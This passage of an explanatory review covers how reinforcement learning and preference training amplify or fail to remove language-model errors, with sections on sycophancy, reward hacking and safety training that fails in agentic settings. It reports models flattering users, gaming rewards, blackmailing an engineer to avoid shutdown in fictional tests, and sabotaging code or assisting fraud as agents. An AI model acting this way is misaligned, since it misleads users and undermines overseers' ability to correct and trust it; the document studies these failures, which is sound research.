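In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite about negative gradients. When failures dominate a group, they argue, suppressing them spreads their probability over many other tokens, which makes the model's output more random instead of more concentrated.

The four-answer example reconciles the two views. Punishing the unlikely answer D moved probability to the most likely answer, while punishing the most likely answer spread its probability over the others. On-policy failures consist mostly of likely tokens, which favours Shi and colleagues' account on average. But a long response also contains some unlikely tokens, and at those positions an update on a small group can still move probability to the most likely token.

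Shi and colleagues address the shortage of successes by having the model retry. After a failed attempt, the model uses feedback such as error messages to find the step where it went wrong, writes itself guidance and continues from there. Training then uses the corrected continuation without the guidance, so the model must learn to produce it unaided. They also multiply the advantages of successful attempts by 3, so that a few successes can outweigh many failures. They report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods on maths and on tasks such as web shopping.

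### An experiment in which the favourite wrong answer fell

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, measured how reinforcement learning affects a model's most common answer when that answer is wrong. They trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on 6,400 maths problems, with rewards based on the true answers, and tested it on 512 others. Before training, they sampled 64 answers to each test problem, using the first 32 to identify the most common answer and the other 32 to measure the starting hit rates. If they had used the same samples for both, an answer that came first partly by luck would have seemed to decline even without training.

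On 121 problems, the most common answer was wrong but at least one of the first 32 samples was right. On another 82, none of the 32 was right. The wrong-mode hit rate is the share of samples that land on the wrong answer that was most common before training. Lin and colleagues also split the trained model's weight changes into two parts: those along six directions in which small changes affect the model's output most, and all the rest. The first part mainly makes responses longer.

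| Model | Hit rate, right answer had support | Hit rate, no correct samples | Accuracy gain where the right answer had support, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.22 | |
| After 100 steps | 0.11 | 0.13 | 49.9 |
| Lengthening part only | 0.11 | 0.09 | 31.2 |
| Remaining part only | 0.27 | 0.23 | 15.8 |

Where the right answer had support, the originally most likely answer lost about 60% of its probability, and the right answer clearly overtook it on average. The hit rate also fell where no sample had been correct. GRPO never trained on the test problems, so this is consistent with the arithmetic of all-wrong groups. The model can't learn from a prompt without successes, but learning from successes on other prompts can change how it answers that one.

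The breakdown suggests that the model's most likely wrong answers became less common mainly because it reasoned for longer. Lin and colleagues had used a prompt that suppresses the model's usual thinking stage. On the harder problems, allowing the untrained model to think raised its accuracy from 25.8% to 61.4%, close to the 62.9% that training achieved without the thinking stage. Many of these wrong answers were therefore ones the model gave when it had to answer quickly.

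Part of the fall may come from responses being cut off rather than corrected. A response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so it can't repeat the old mistake. On the harder problems, the limit cut off none of the untrained model's responses, 12.3% of the trained model's, and 26.3% of those from the version with only the lengthening part. These cutoffs can't explain the trained model's whole drop from 0.28 to 0.11, but they make the lengthening part's low hit rates look better than they are.

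A falling hit rate also doesn't show whether the old favourite became a smaller share of the remaining errors. If the model had been right 15% of the time on the 121 problems before training, the favourite would have made up 33% of its errors before training and 31% afterwards. These results come from a single training run of a small model whose favourite wrong answers started at an average probability of 28%, so they are weak evidence about errors that start at 90% or more.

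### Checkers that reward wrong answers

When the true answer isn't available, the reward has to come from a checker that can be wrong, such as unit tests that miss bugs or a model acting as judge that makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models such a checker by how often it passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. The result of training depends on the first rate minus the second, known as Youden's index. If the index is positive, the total probability of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

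A checker that passes 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has an index of 0.5, so training still works. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by adding noise to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

Their basic model gives all wrong answers the same chance of passing. The strongest error may pass more often, because a checker can miss a plausible mistake. Suppose a checker passes the correct answer 90% of the time, the strongest error 95% of the time and other errors 5% of the time. With the probabilities from the half-marks example, it passes about 87% of wrong answers, so the index is slightly positive. But the strongest error has the highest expected reward, so training will eventually settle on it. As the other errors disappear, the pass rate for wrong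 answers rises towards 95% and the index turns negative.

The half-marks example corresponds to a checker that always passes the correct answer and passes the strongest error half the time. The checker's index is 0.55, yet the correct answer lost probability for the first 90 steps. A positive index therefore doesn't guarantee steady progress when errors differ in how often they pass. A reward that consistently prefers the strongest error, for instance because that error flatters the user, reinforces it even without noise.

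Majority-vote rewards are computed without true answers and explicitly favour the model's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, it receives a reward of 1 and the correct answer receives 0. If their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01, the wrong answer's logit rises by 0.09 and the correct answer's falls by 0.009.

Lin and colleagues also ran this version, fixing each training problem's most common answer before training began. That answer was right on 62.7% of the problems that had one. After 40 steps, accuracy on the test problems had risen by 20.0 points, and the hit rate where the right answer had support had fallen from 0.28 to 0.22. By step 100, the accuracy gain had shrunk to 16.9 points and that hit rate had risen to 0.30. Where none of the original samples was correct, the hit rate rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts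 ended 4.9 points lower than it started, although a single attempt was still much more likely to be right than before training.

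## Sycophancy and unsafe behaviour that remained after a fix

When a checker passes a wrong answer more often than the right one, reinforcement learning moves the model towards the wrong answer. Similarly, a reward based on human approval can favour sycophancy, because people often prefer replies that agree with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. They measure it on prompts in which the user conveys a false belief:

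$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)\Big]$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ endorses the false belief in prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, so $S$ is the average probability that the model endorses the false belief. Because $S$ counts every such reply, sycophancy is a dominant failure mode here, not a strongest error. $S$ can fall even if the most probable sycophantic reply to some prompt becomes more likely.

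### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

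Changes to a reward can look harmless individually but cause harm together. Suppose the original reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering reply by 0.25. With either signal alone, the honest reply still leads by 0.15. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.10, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

The update passed OpenAI's review. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used in the reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would also do well in the trial.

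OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The rollback only restored an earlier model, so it removed the increase in sycophancy but left whatever sycophancy that model already had. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed.

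### Sycophancy in later models

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the considerations for and against the user's position in each model's first response. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and newer models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than older ones. But a reply to someone with a good plan should contain more support than opposition, so this imbalance doesn't prove that a model made a mistake.

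In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training, using three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, the Perez benchmark how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

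| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
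| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell at every training stage, but the final model still abandoned more than 40% of its correct answers under pressure.

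Three of the four increases occurred in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that sycophantic agreement in this model more than doubled during DPO. Yang and colleagues find rises of only 2 to 4 points at that stage, presumably because they use different tests. OLMo's largest rise after DPO, from 81.8% to 93.5% on Perez, came during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where the reward didn't depend on anyone's approval, so a reward for pleasing people can't explain every increase.

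The SycEval figures warrant some caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, notes that SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's objections together. Yang and colleagues also removed incoherent responses, which were most common in base models, so the base models' figures come from a more selective set of answers.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

A model can also become less likely to change its answer without becoming less responsive to the user's claim. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects in 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. It measures the right answer's lead over a wrong option in logits, and how much that lead shrinks when the prompt contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B." The answer can switch to B only if the claim removes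 the entire lead.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.80 and option B has 0.10, so the right answer leads by 2.08 in log probability. A user's claim that reduces this lead by 2.5 makes B more likely than the right answer. If further training raises the right answer to 0.96 and lowers B to 0.01, the lead grows to 4.56. The same claim still reduces the lead by 2.5, but the right answer remains about eight times as likely as B. The problem would appear fixed in a test that counts only changed answers, even though the user's claim has the same effect on the lead.

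Yao and colleagues found this kind of deference in every base model they tested. Each gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Later training changed the strength of these effects and made the models firmer.

When a user said only that an answer seemed wrong, base models mostly kept the answer. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did, regardless of how confident it had been. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. The size of the logit lead can't explain this, which looks more like a learned habit of complying when someone disagrees.

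### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training increases sycophancy. They start from the problem behind DPO, a reward combined with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. Writing $k$ for $1/\beta$, the exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's probability grows or shrinks according to its reward. For sycophancy, it is enough to divide the replies into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over corrections.

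Suppose every agreeing reply earns a reward 1 higher than every correction. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of $e^k$.

| $k$ | $\beta$ | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 83% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident of the facts has little sycophancy to amplify. That holds when $k$ is small, but in the last row even a model that almost never agreed at first ends up agreeing nearly every time.

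This differs from the squeezing effect because a rare kind of reply can become the most common if it gets a higher reward. The reward determines which kind of reply the model ends up giving. In practice, the softmax arithmetic affects how long that takes, because reinforcement learning seldom samples a rare reply.

The same reward can also lower sycophancy in a short training run and raise it in a longer one. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, nine in ten agreeing replies get 0, and the tenth, which is especially charming, gets 3. Corrections get more reward on average, so in a short run ($k = 0.1$) agreement drops slightly, from 20% to 19%. In a longer run ($k = 2$), the charming replies dominate the average of $e^{kr}$, and agreement rises to 58%.

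A reward model learns whether to favour agreement or correction from people's comparisons of agreeing and correcting replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the model can fit people's preferences exactly, which one it favours depends on the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. How often people prefer that reply isn't enough to determine the result. Suppose raters prefer a particular agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. They prefer the agreeing reply in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction.

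To see how often reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

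As with squeezing, an average can hide this split. Suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time on every prompt, and the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts. If training raises agreement to 60% on those prompts and lowers it to 10% on the rest, the overall rate falls to 27.5%, even though sycophancy has doubled on the first group.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is

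$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

In the example where agreement always earns 1 more in reward, $\lambda$ is 1, and a model that started at 20% sycophancy stays at 20%. The penalty therefore prevents amplification but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, which a model under training might learn to evade. The paper derives this penalty but doesn't test it.

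Removing the training examples that cause sycophancy may not be enough to eliminate it. In the OLMo experiments, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that a random 75,000 preference pairs, under 30% of the dataset, produced as much sycophancy as the full dataset. The signal was hard to filter out because it was spread thinly across the data.

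### Reward models that side with a mistaken user

Reward models have improved, but they still reward agreement with wrong answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on maths and knowledge questions. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
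|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best reward model tested gave the higher reward to the answer that agreed with a mistaken user on about a quarter of the questions it could otherwise judge correctly. More training on that reward would strengthen sycophancy on those questions. This is worse than giving a wrong answer partial credit, which only slows the correction.

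Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases without retraining. For each bias, they took two sets of responses that differed mainly in the unwanted feature, averaged a reward model's internal activations over each set, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each response's activations before computing its reward.

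This worked fairly well for a bias about length. With 64 candidate solutions per maths problem, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the highest-scoring solution rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks.

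Sycophancy is hard to isolate because agreeing with the user is often correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. Removing the weights most responsible for sycophancy made the model less sycophantic, even on new questions, but also less likely to revise its answers when a credible source gave a reason to.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can also produce the opposite bias. The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers. Several newer models, trained on data meant to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer expressed with doubt, so using them in training can make a model sound confident when it is wrong.

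### Looking for sycophancy inside a corrected model

A model that has stopped giving sycophantic answers may still be easy to make sycophantic again. The blog post *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* describes one person's attempt to test this on Qwen3-8B. SFT on 3,236 flattering replies to factual questions raised an overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. Under a simple challenge, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers, up from 26%. DPO on 3,074 pairs, each with the honest reply marked as preferred over a sycophantic one, then lowered the overall score to 0.268 and the share of abandoned answers to 26%.

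By this measure, nearly all the sycophancy that remained after DPO was there before the experiment. The model recovered less well when users suggested a wrong answer, with a sycophancy score of 0.447 after correction, compared with 0.393 for the original model.

The experimenter then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the sycophantic model's internal activations on a prompt whether the reply would be sycophantic. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic case above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.677 on the corrected model and 0.611 on the original, which had never had the sycophancy training.

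The corrected model also relearned sycophancy much faster. After five training steps on the flattering replies, user pressure increased its measured sycophancy by 0.280. For the original model, the increase was only 0.255 after 50 steps.

This is one person's experiment on one model, and the probe gap is small, at 0.066. *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, a later post in the same series, reports new probe runs that put the original model at 0.661. That differs from the model's earlier figure by 0.05, which is almost as large as the gap. The experimenter could not repeat the test on the DPO model because it no longer existed.

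In the later post, a model's overall sycophancy score was just 0.166 after DPO on better preference pairs, which a larger model had prepared using written principles. Yet a new probe trained on that model scored up to 0.877, slightly higher than on the deliberately sycophantic model. A model may need to represent the difference between flattery and honesty to choose honesty, so a high probe score isn't evidence that it tends to flatter. Probes don't show whether the model uses what they detect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) addresses this by altering a model's activations along the directions its probes found and measuring how the answers change.

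Fast relearning is stronger evidence that something remained, because it involves behaviour, but it has more than one explanation. The corrected model had already trained on the same replies, so it may have been recalling examples. The sycophantic reply may also have remained almost as likely as the honest one on many prompts. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the sycophantic one has probability 0.45 in the corrected model and 0.10 in the original. Greedy decoding gives the honest reply in both cases, but by the earlier formula for SFT, the original model needs about eight times as much training before the sycophantic reply becomes the more likely one. Measuring the probabilities before retraining would show whether the corrected model started out closer to sycophancy.

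*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* hypothesises that sycophancy remained after DPO because DPO used the sycophantic model as its reference and penalised large departures from it. Training on the same pairs with SimPO, which has no reference model, gave an overall score of 0.176. The original probe fell to 0.503 on the SimPO model, which is chance, but a new probe could still predict that model's sycophancy, at about 0.73, even after the experimenter removed the main direction. SimPO also differs from DPO in its training settings and in how it treats response length, so the missing reference model may not explain the different results.

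The errors that remained on other questions after DPO probably have more to do with what the training pairs failed to cover than with DPO's fading gradient. The reward margin on the training pairs reached 7.13. If $\beta$ was 0.1, honest replies had gained 71 in log-probability relative to sycophantic ones, enough to reverse all but very large gaps. In one of the remaining errors, a user asked which sport uses the terms House, Hogline, Hacks and Button, and suggested ice hockey. The original, sycophantic and DPO-corrected models all agreed, and the original and DPO-corrected models also invented supporting details. Only the SimPO model correctly said curling.

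### Safety training that worked only in chat

Training prompts matter even more for models that act as agents, using tools and carrying out tasks with little supervision. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack (earning rewards without doing the task as intended) and had also become more broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced these models' misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests.

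This differs from the refusal experiment, where training made unsafe answers more common. Here the training worked on prompts like those it used, but much of the improvement did not carry over to other tasks.

In the three-factor account of training, training on one prompt has little effect on prompts that the model treats as dissimilar. Suppose that in both a chat and an agentic task, an unsafe response has a probability of 60% and a safe one has 40%. Training on chats lowers the unsafe response's logit lead by 5 in chat, and a tenth of that change, 0.5, carries over to the agentic task. The probability of the unsafe response falls to 1% in chat but only to 48% in the agentic task.

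More training on the same kind of chats would then do little. With only 1% of chat replies unsafe, most groups of sampled replies contain no unsafe ones, so reinforcement learning has nothing in them to correct, even though the model still fails about half the time elsewhere. The softmax arithmetic explains the loss of signal, but where the unsafe behaviour remains depends on the choice of prompts.

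MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation prompting as a fix. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way by default. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests without the instruction, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the instruction to existing transcripts and used them for supervised fine-tuning, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests.

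### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such fixes remove misalignment or confine it to certain contexts. They built on the finding that fine-tuning a model on insecure code also makes it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, with and without a code-like answer format.

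| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When questions lacked that format, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture. Training on the helpful chats had taught the models how to behave in chats, but it did not stop them from behaving differently when a question resembled the insecure code.

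In this experiment, training on the helpful chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, though a little misalignment remained. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary test. With the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none.

Inoculation prompting had a similar limit. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they later put the same instruction before unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the wrong training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning that led to each wrong answer cut the rate from 18.4% to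 3.1%, although part of that drop also occurred when the reasoning was left blank.

These differences may help explain why inoculation worked better at Anthropic, whose models learned from their own responses and reasoned throughout. But Dubiński and colleagues used only SFT on fairly small datasets, so they can't confirm that the same factors matter in reinforcement learning.

### What reduced misalignment in Claude

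Anthropic found the same gap in the safety training of its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the blackmail mainly to a gap in what the safety training covered, rather than to any part of training having rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so in agentic scenarios the models relied on what they had learned in pre-training, including stories about AI systems that behave badly.

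The evidence is indirect but consistent. Misalignment fell during reinforcement learning on safety tasks, even without the new methods, which would be surprising if those rewards were the source of the misalignment. It fell faster when chat-based safety prompts included descriptions of tools, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of supervised fine-tuning data and measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

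| Added training data | Size, in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row shows that covering the right kind of prompt isn't always enough. Every transcript showed good behaviour in a scenario much like the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. The way the transcripts were selected may be part of the reason. The researchers generated responses with Claude and discarded those in which the assistant misbehaved. Scenarios in which Claude nearly always misbehaved would therefore have contributed few transcripts, much as GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt on which every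 sampled answer is wrong. But better reasoning in the responses made a large difference on similar scenarios, so the content of the examples also mattered.

The advice data worked even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in every chat. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's intended values. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about those values, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

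Training on scenarios close to the test made the test less informative. This training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from the training scenarios the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Opus 4.5's score of 0% applies only to the scenarios they tested.

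*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in frontier models, which sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as agents. These behaviours differ from the blackmail that Anthropic had trained against, so they don't show that the old failure survived, but they suggest that fixing one kind of agentic scenario leaves others uncorrected.

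## How to detect a dominant error that has survived

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong before corrective training and 25% afterwards, and one particular wrong answer makes up 20% of all answers both times. The error rate has fallen by more than a third, but that wrong answer is just as common as before, and its share of all wrong answers has risen from 50% to 80%.

An error's share of all errors can mislead too. Here it rose only because other errors disappeared, and Ran and colleagues give the same caution about their physics results. To find out whether an error survived, a developer has to measure that error on the same prompts before and after training.

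### Before training

The developer samples answers to each prompt from the model before corrective training, or from a saved copy of that version. Sampling at a temperature of 1 makes the answer frequencies reflect the model's own probabilities. The developer then groups equivalent answers, and the largest group of wrong answers is the strongest error.

In a small batch of samples, the most frequent wrong answer may not be the most likely one. If two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.20, the less likely one appears more often than the other in about 22% of batches of 32 samples, and in about 1% of batches of 350.

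Using the same samples to identify the dominant error and measure its frequency overstates how common it is. Suppose four wrong answers each have a probability of 0.20. In a batch of 32 samples, the most common of them will on average make up about 28% of the batch. In a fresh batch from the same model, that answer's average share would be 20%, which would look like a correction of 8 percentage points. Using one batch to identify the error and another to measure its frequency, as Lin and colleagues did, avoids this.

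The first batch also sorts the prompts into three groups: those where the model's most common answer is right, those where it is wrong but the right answer appears at least once, and those where the right answer never appears. The model may still be able to answer some prompts in the last group, because the right answer could have a probability of up to about 9% even if none of 32 samples is right.

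It also helps to record what the model knew before training. Xue and colleagues count the base model as knowing an answer if its accuracy on the question is above 80% without any examples. If the model knew the answer but gets it wrong after training, then training introduced the error rather than failing to remove it.

### During training

At each checkpoint, the developer records the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response, the greedy response and the strongest error found at the start. The usual preference-training metrics cover only the preferred and rejected responses. In the four-answer example, a negative gradient on D raised the strongest error, A, from 0.60 to 0.70, while D fell from 0.02 to 0.005 and the correct answer, C, fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Without the curve for A, the training looks successful, because C went from 12.5 times as likely as D to about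 40 times.

If the preferred response and the recorded error both lose probability, some other answer must be gaining it, and the developer needs to sample again to find that answer. Generating the model's actual greedy answer at every checkpoint is better than relying on Ren and Sutherland's greedy sum. The CHES score can flag risky pairs before training starts, but it doesn't identify which answer will gain probability.

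Average token entropy, a common measure of whether a model is losing variety, is a poor substitute for these curves. When Lin and colleagues rewarded the majority answer, the model settled on wrong answers to many problems, yet its entropy fell by only 0.015 nats per token. Entropy fell more, by 0.066 nats per token, in the run with true rewards, which corrected many errors.

A wrong answer may depend on a few tokens in a long solution. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the model goes from a 60–40 split between two options at that token to 99–1. The entropy at that token drops by about 0.62 nats, but the average over a 2,000-token solution drops by only 0.0003.

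### After training

The final report should give the hit rate of the error that was strongest before training, its share of the remaining errors, its rank, and the model's greedy answer. These measures can support different conclusions about whether the error survived. The table shows them for the invented training run on the Volvo question, where "BMW" is the strongest error.

| Measure | Before training | After training | After slightly more |
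|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of "BMW" | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Share of wrong answers | 77% | 69% | 66% |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greedy answer | BMW | BMW | Volvo |

These figures belong in separate rows for the three groups of prompts, because raising a favourite's probability helps if the favourite was right but hurts if it was wrong. In the majority-vote run, overall accuracy rose even though wrong favourites became more common on the hardest problems.

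Sampled accuracy can also rise because the model puts more probability on the answers that were already most likely. To check for this, Lin and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token entropy was at least as high as before training. With true rewards, 32.2 of the 32.5 points of improvement remained. Greedy accuracy had also risen by 22.1 points, which a change in temperature could not have caused.

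### How many samples it takes

To tell a hit rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, each checkpoint needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent samples. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five.

| Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Samples per checkpoint |
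|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 350 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 1,470 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2,300 |

The second row is the squeezing step from the four-answer example. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, so small shifts on single prompts are hard to confirm. The last row could be a right answer that has lost half its probability. That loss matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, but detecting it takes thousands of samples.

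Estimating the average hit rate over many prompts takes far fewer samples than testing each prompt separately. One sample from each of 350 randomly chosen prompts is enough to detect a rise in the average from 0.60 to 0.70, though it can't identify the prompts responsible. Testing 500 unchanged prompts separately at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 apparent changes, so separate tests need a stricter threshold.

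A developer who can read the model's log-probabilities doesn't need this sampling for a short answer. One pass through the model gives the exact probability of "BMW", and a few more passes cover variants such as "BMW Group". Sampling is still necessary when the model reasons before answering, because the answer's probability then depends on all the reasoning it might have written.

### One meaning in many wordings

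Longer answers also make the strongest error harder to identify. Suppose a model can express a false claim in 600 wordings, each with probability 0.001, and the correct answer in one wording, with probability 0.05. The most probable wording is correct, but the model makes the false claim 60% of the time.

Suppose preference training uses one of the 600 wordings as the rejected response and makes it a thousand times less likely, so its log-probability falls by 6.9. If the other wordings stay as they were, the model still makes the false claim about 60% of the time. Tracking several paraphrases guards against mistaking a drop in one wording for a correction of the error. Sampling responses and grouping them by the claim they make measures the error's total probability directly.

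Two answers can reasonably be grouped together if each implies the other. A program can check this for numbers, but prose usually requires a person or another model. If a grader splits one false belief with a total probability of 0.45 into three groups of 0.15, a correct answer at 0.30 will wrongly appear to be the favourite. The grader should therefore apply the same rule to every checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint gave the answer. Turning each question into multiple choice, as Xue and colleagues did in their unlearned-example test, avoids grouping but can inflate the model's confidence.

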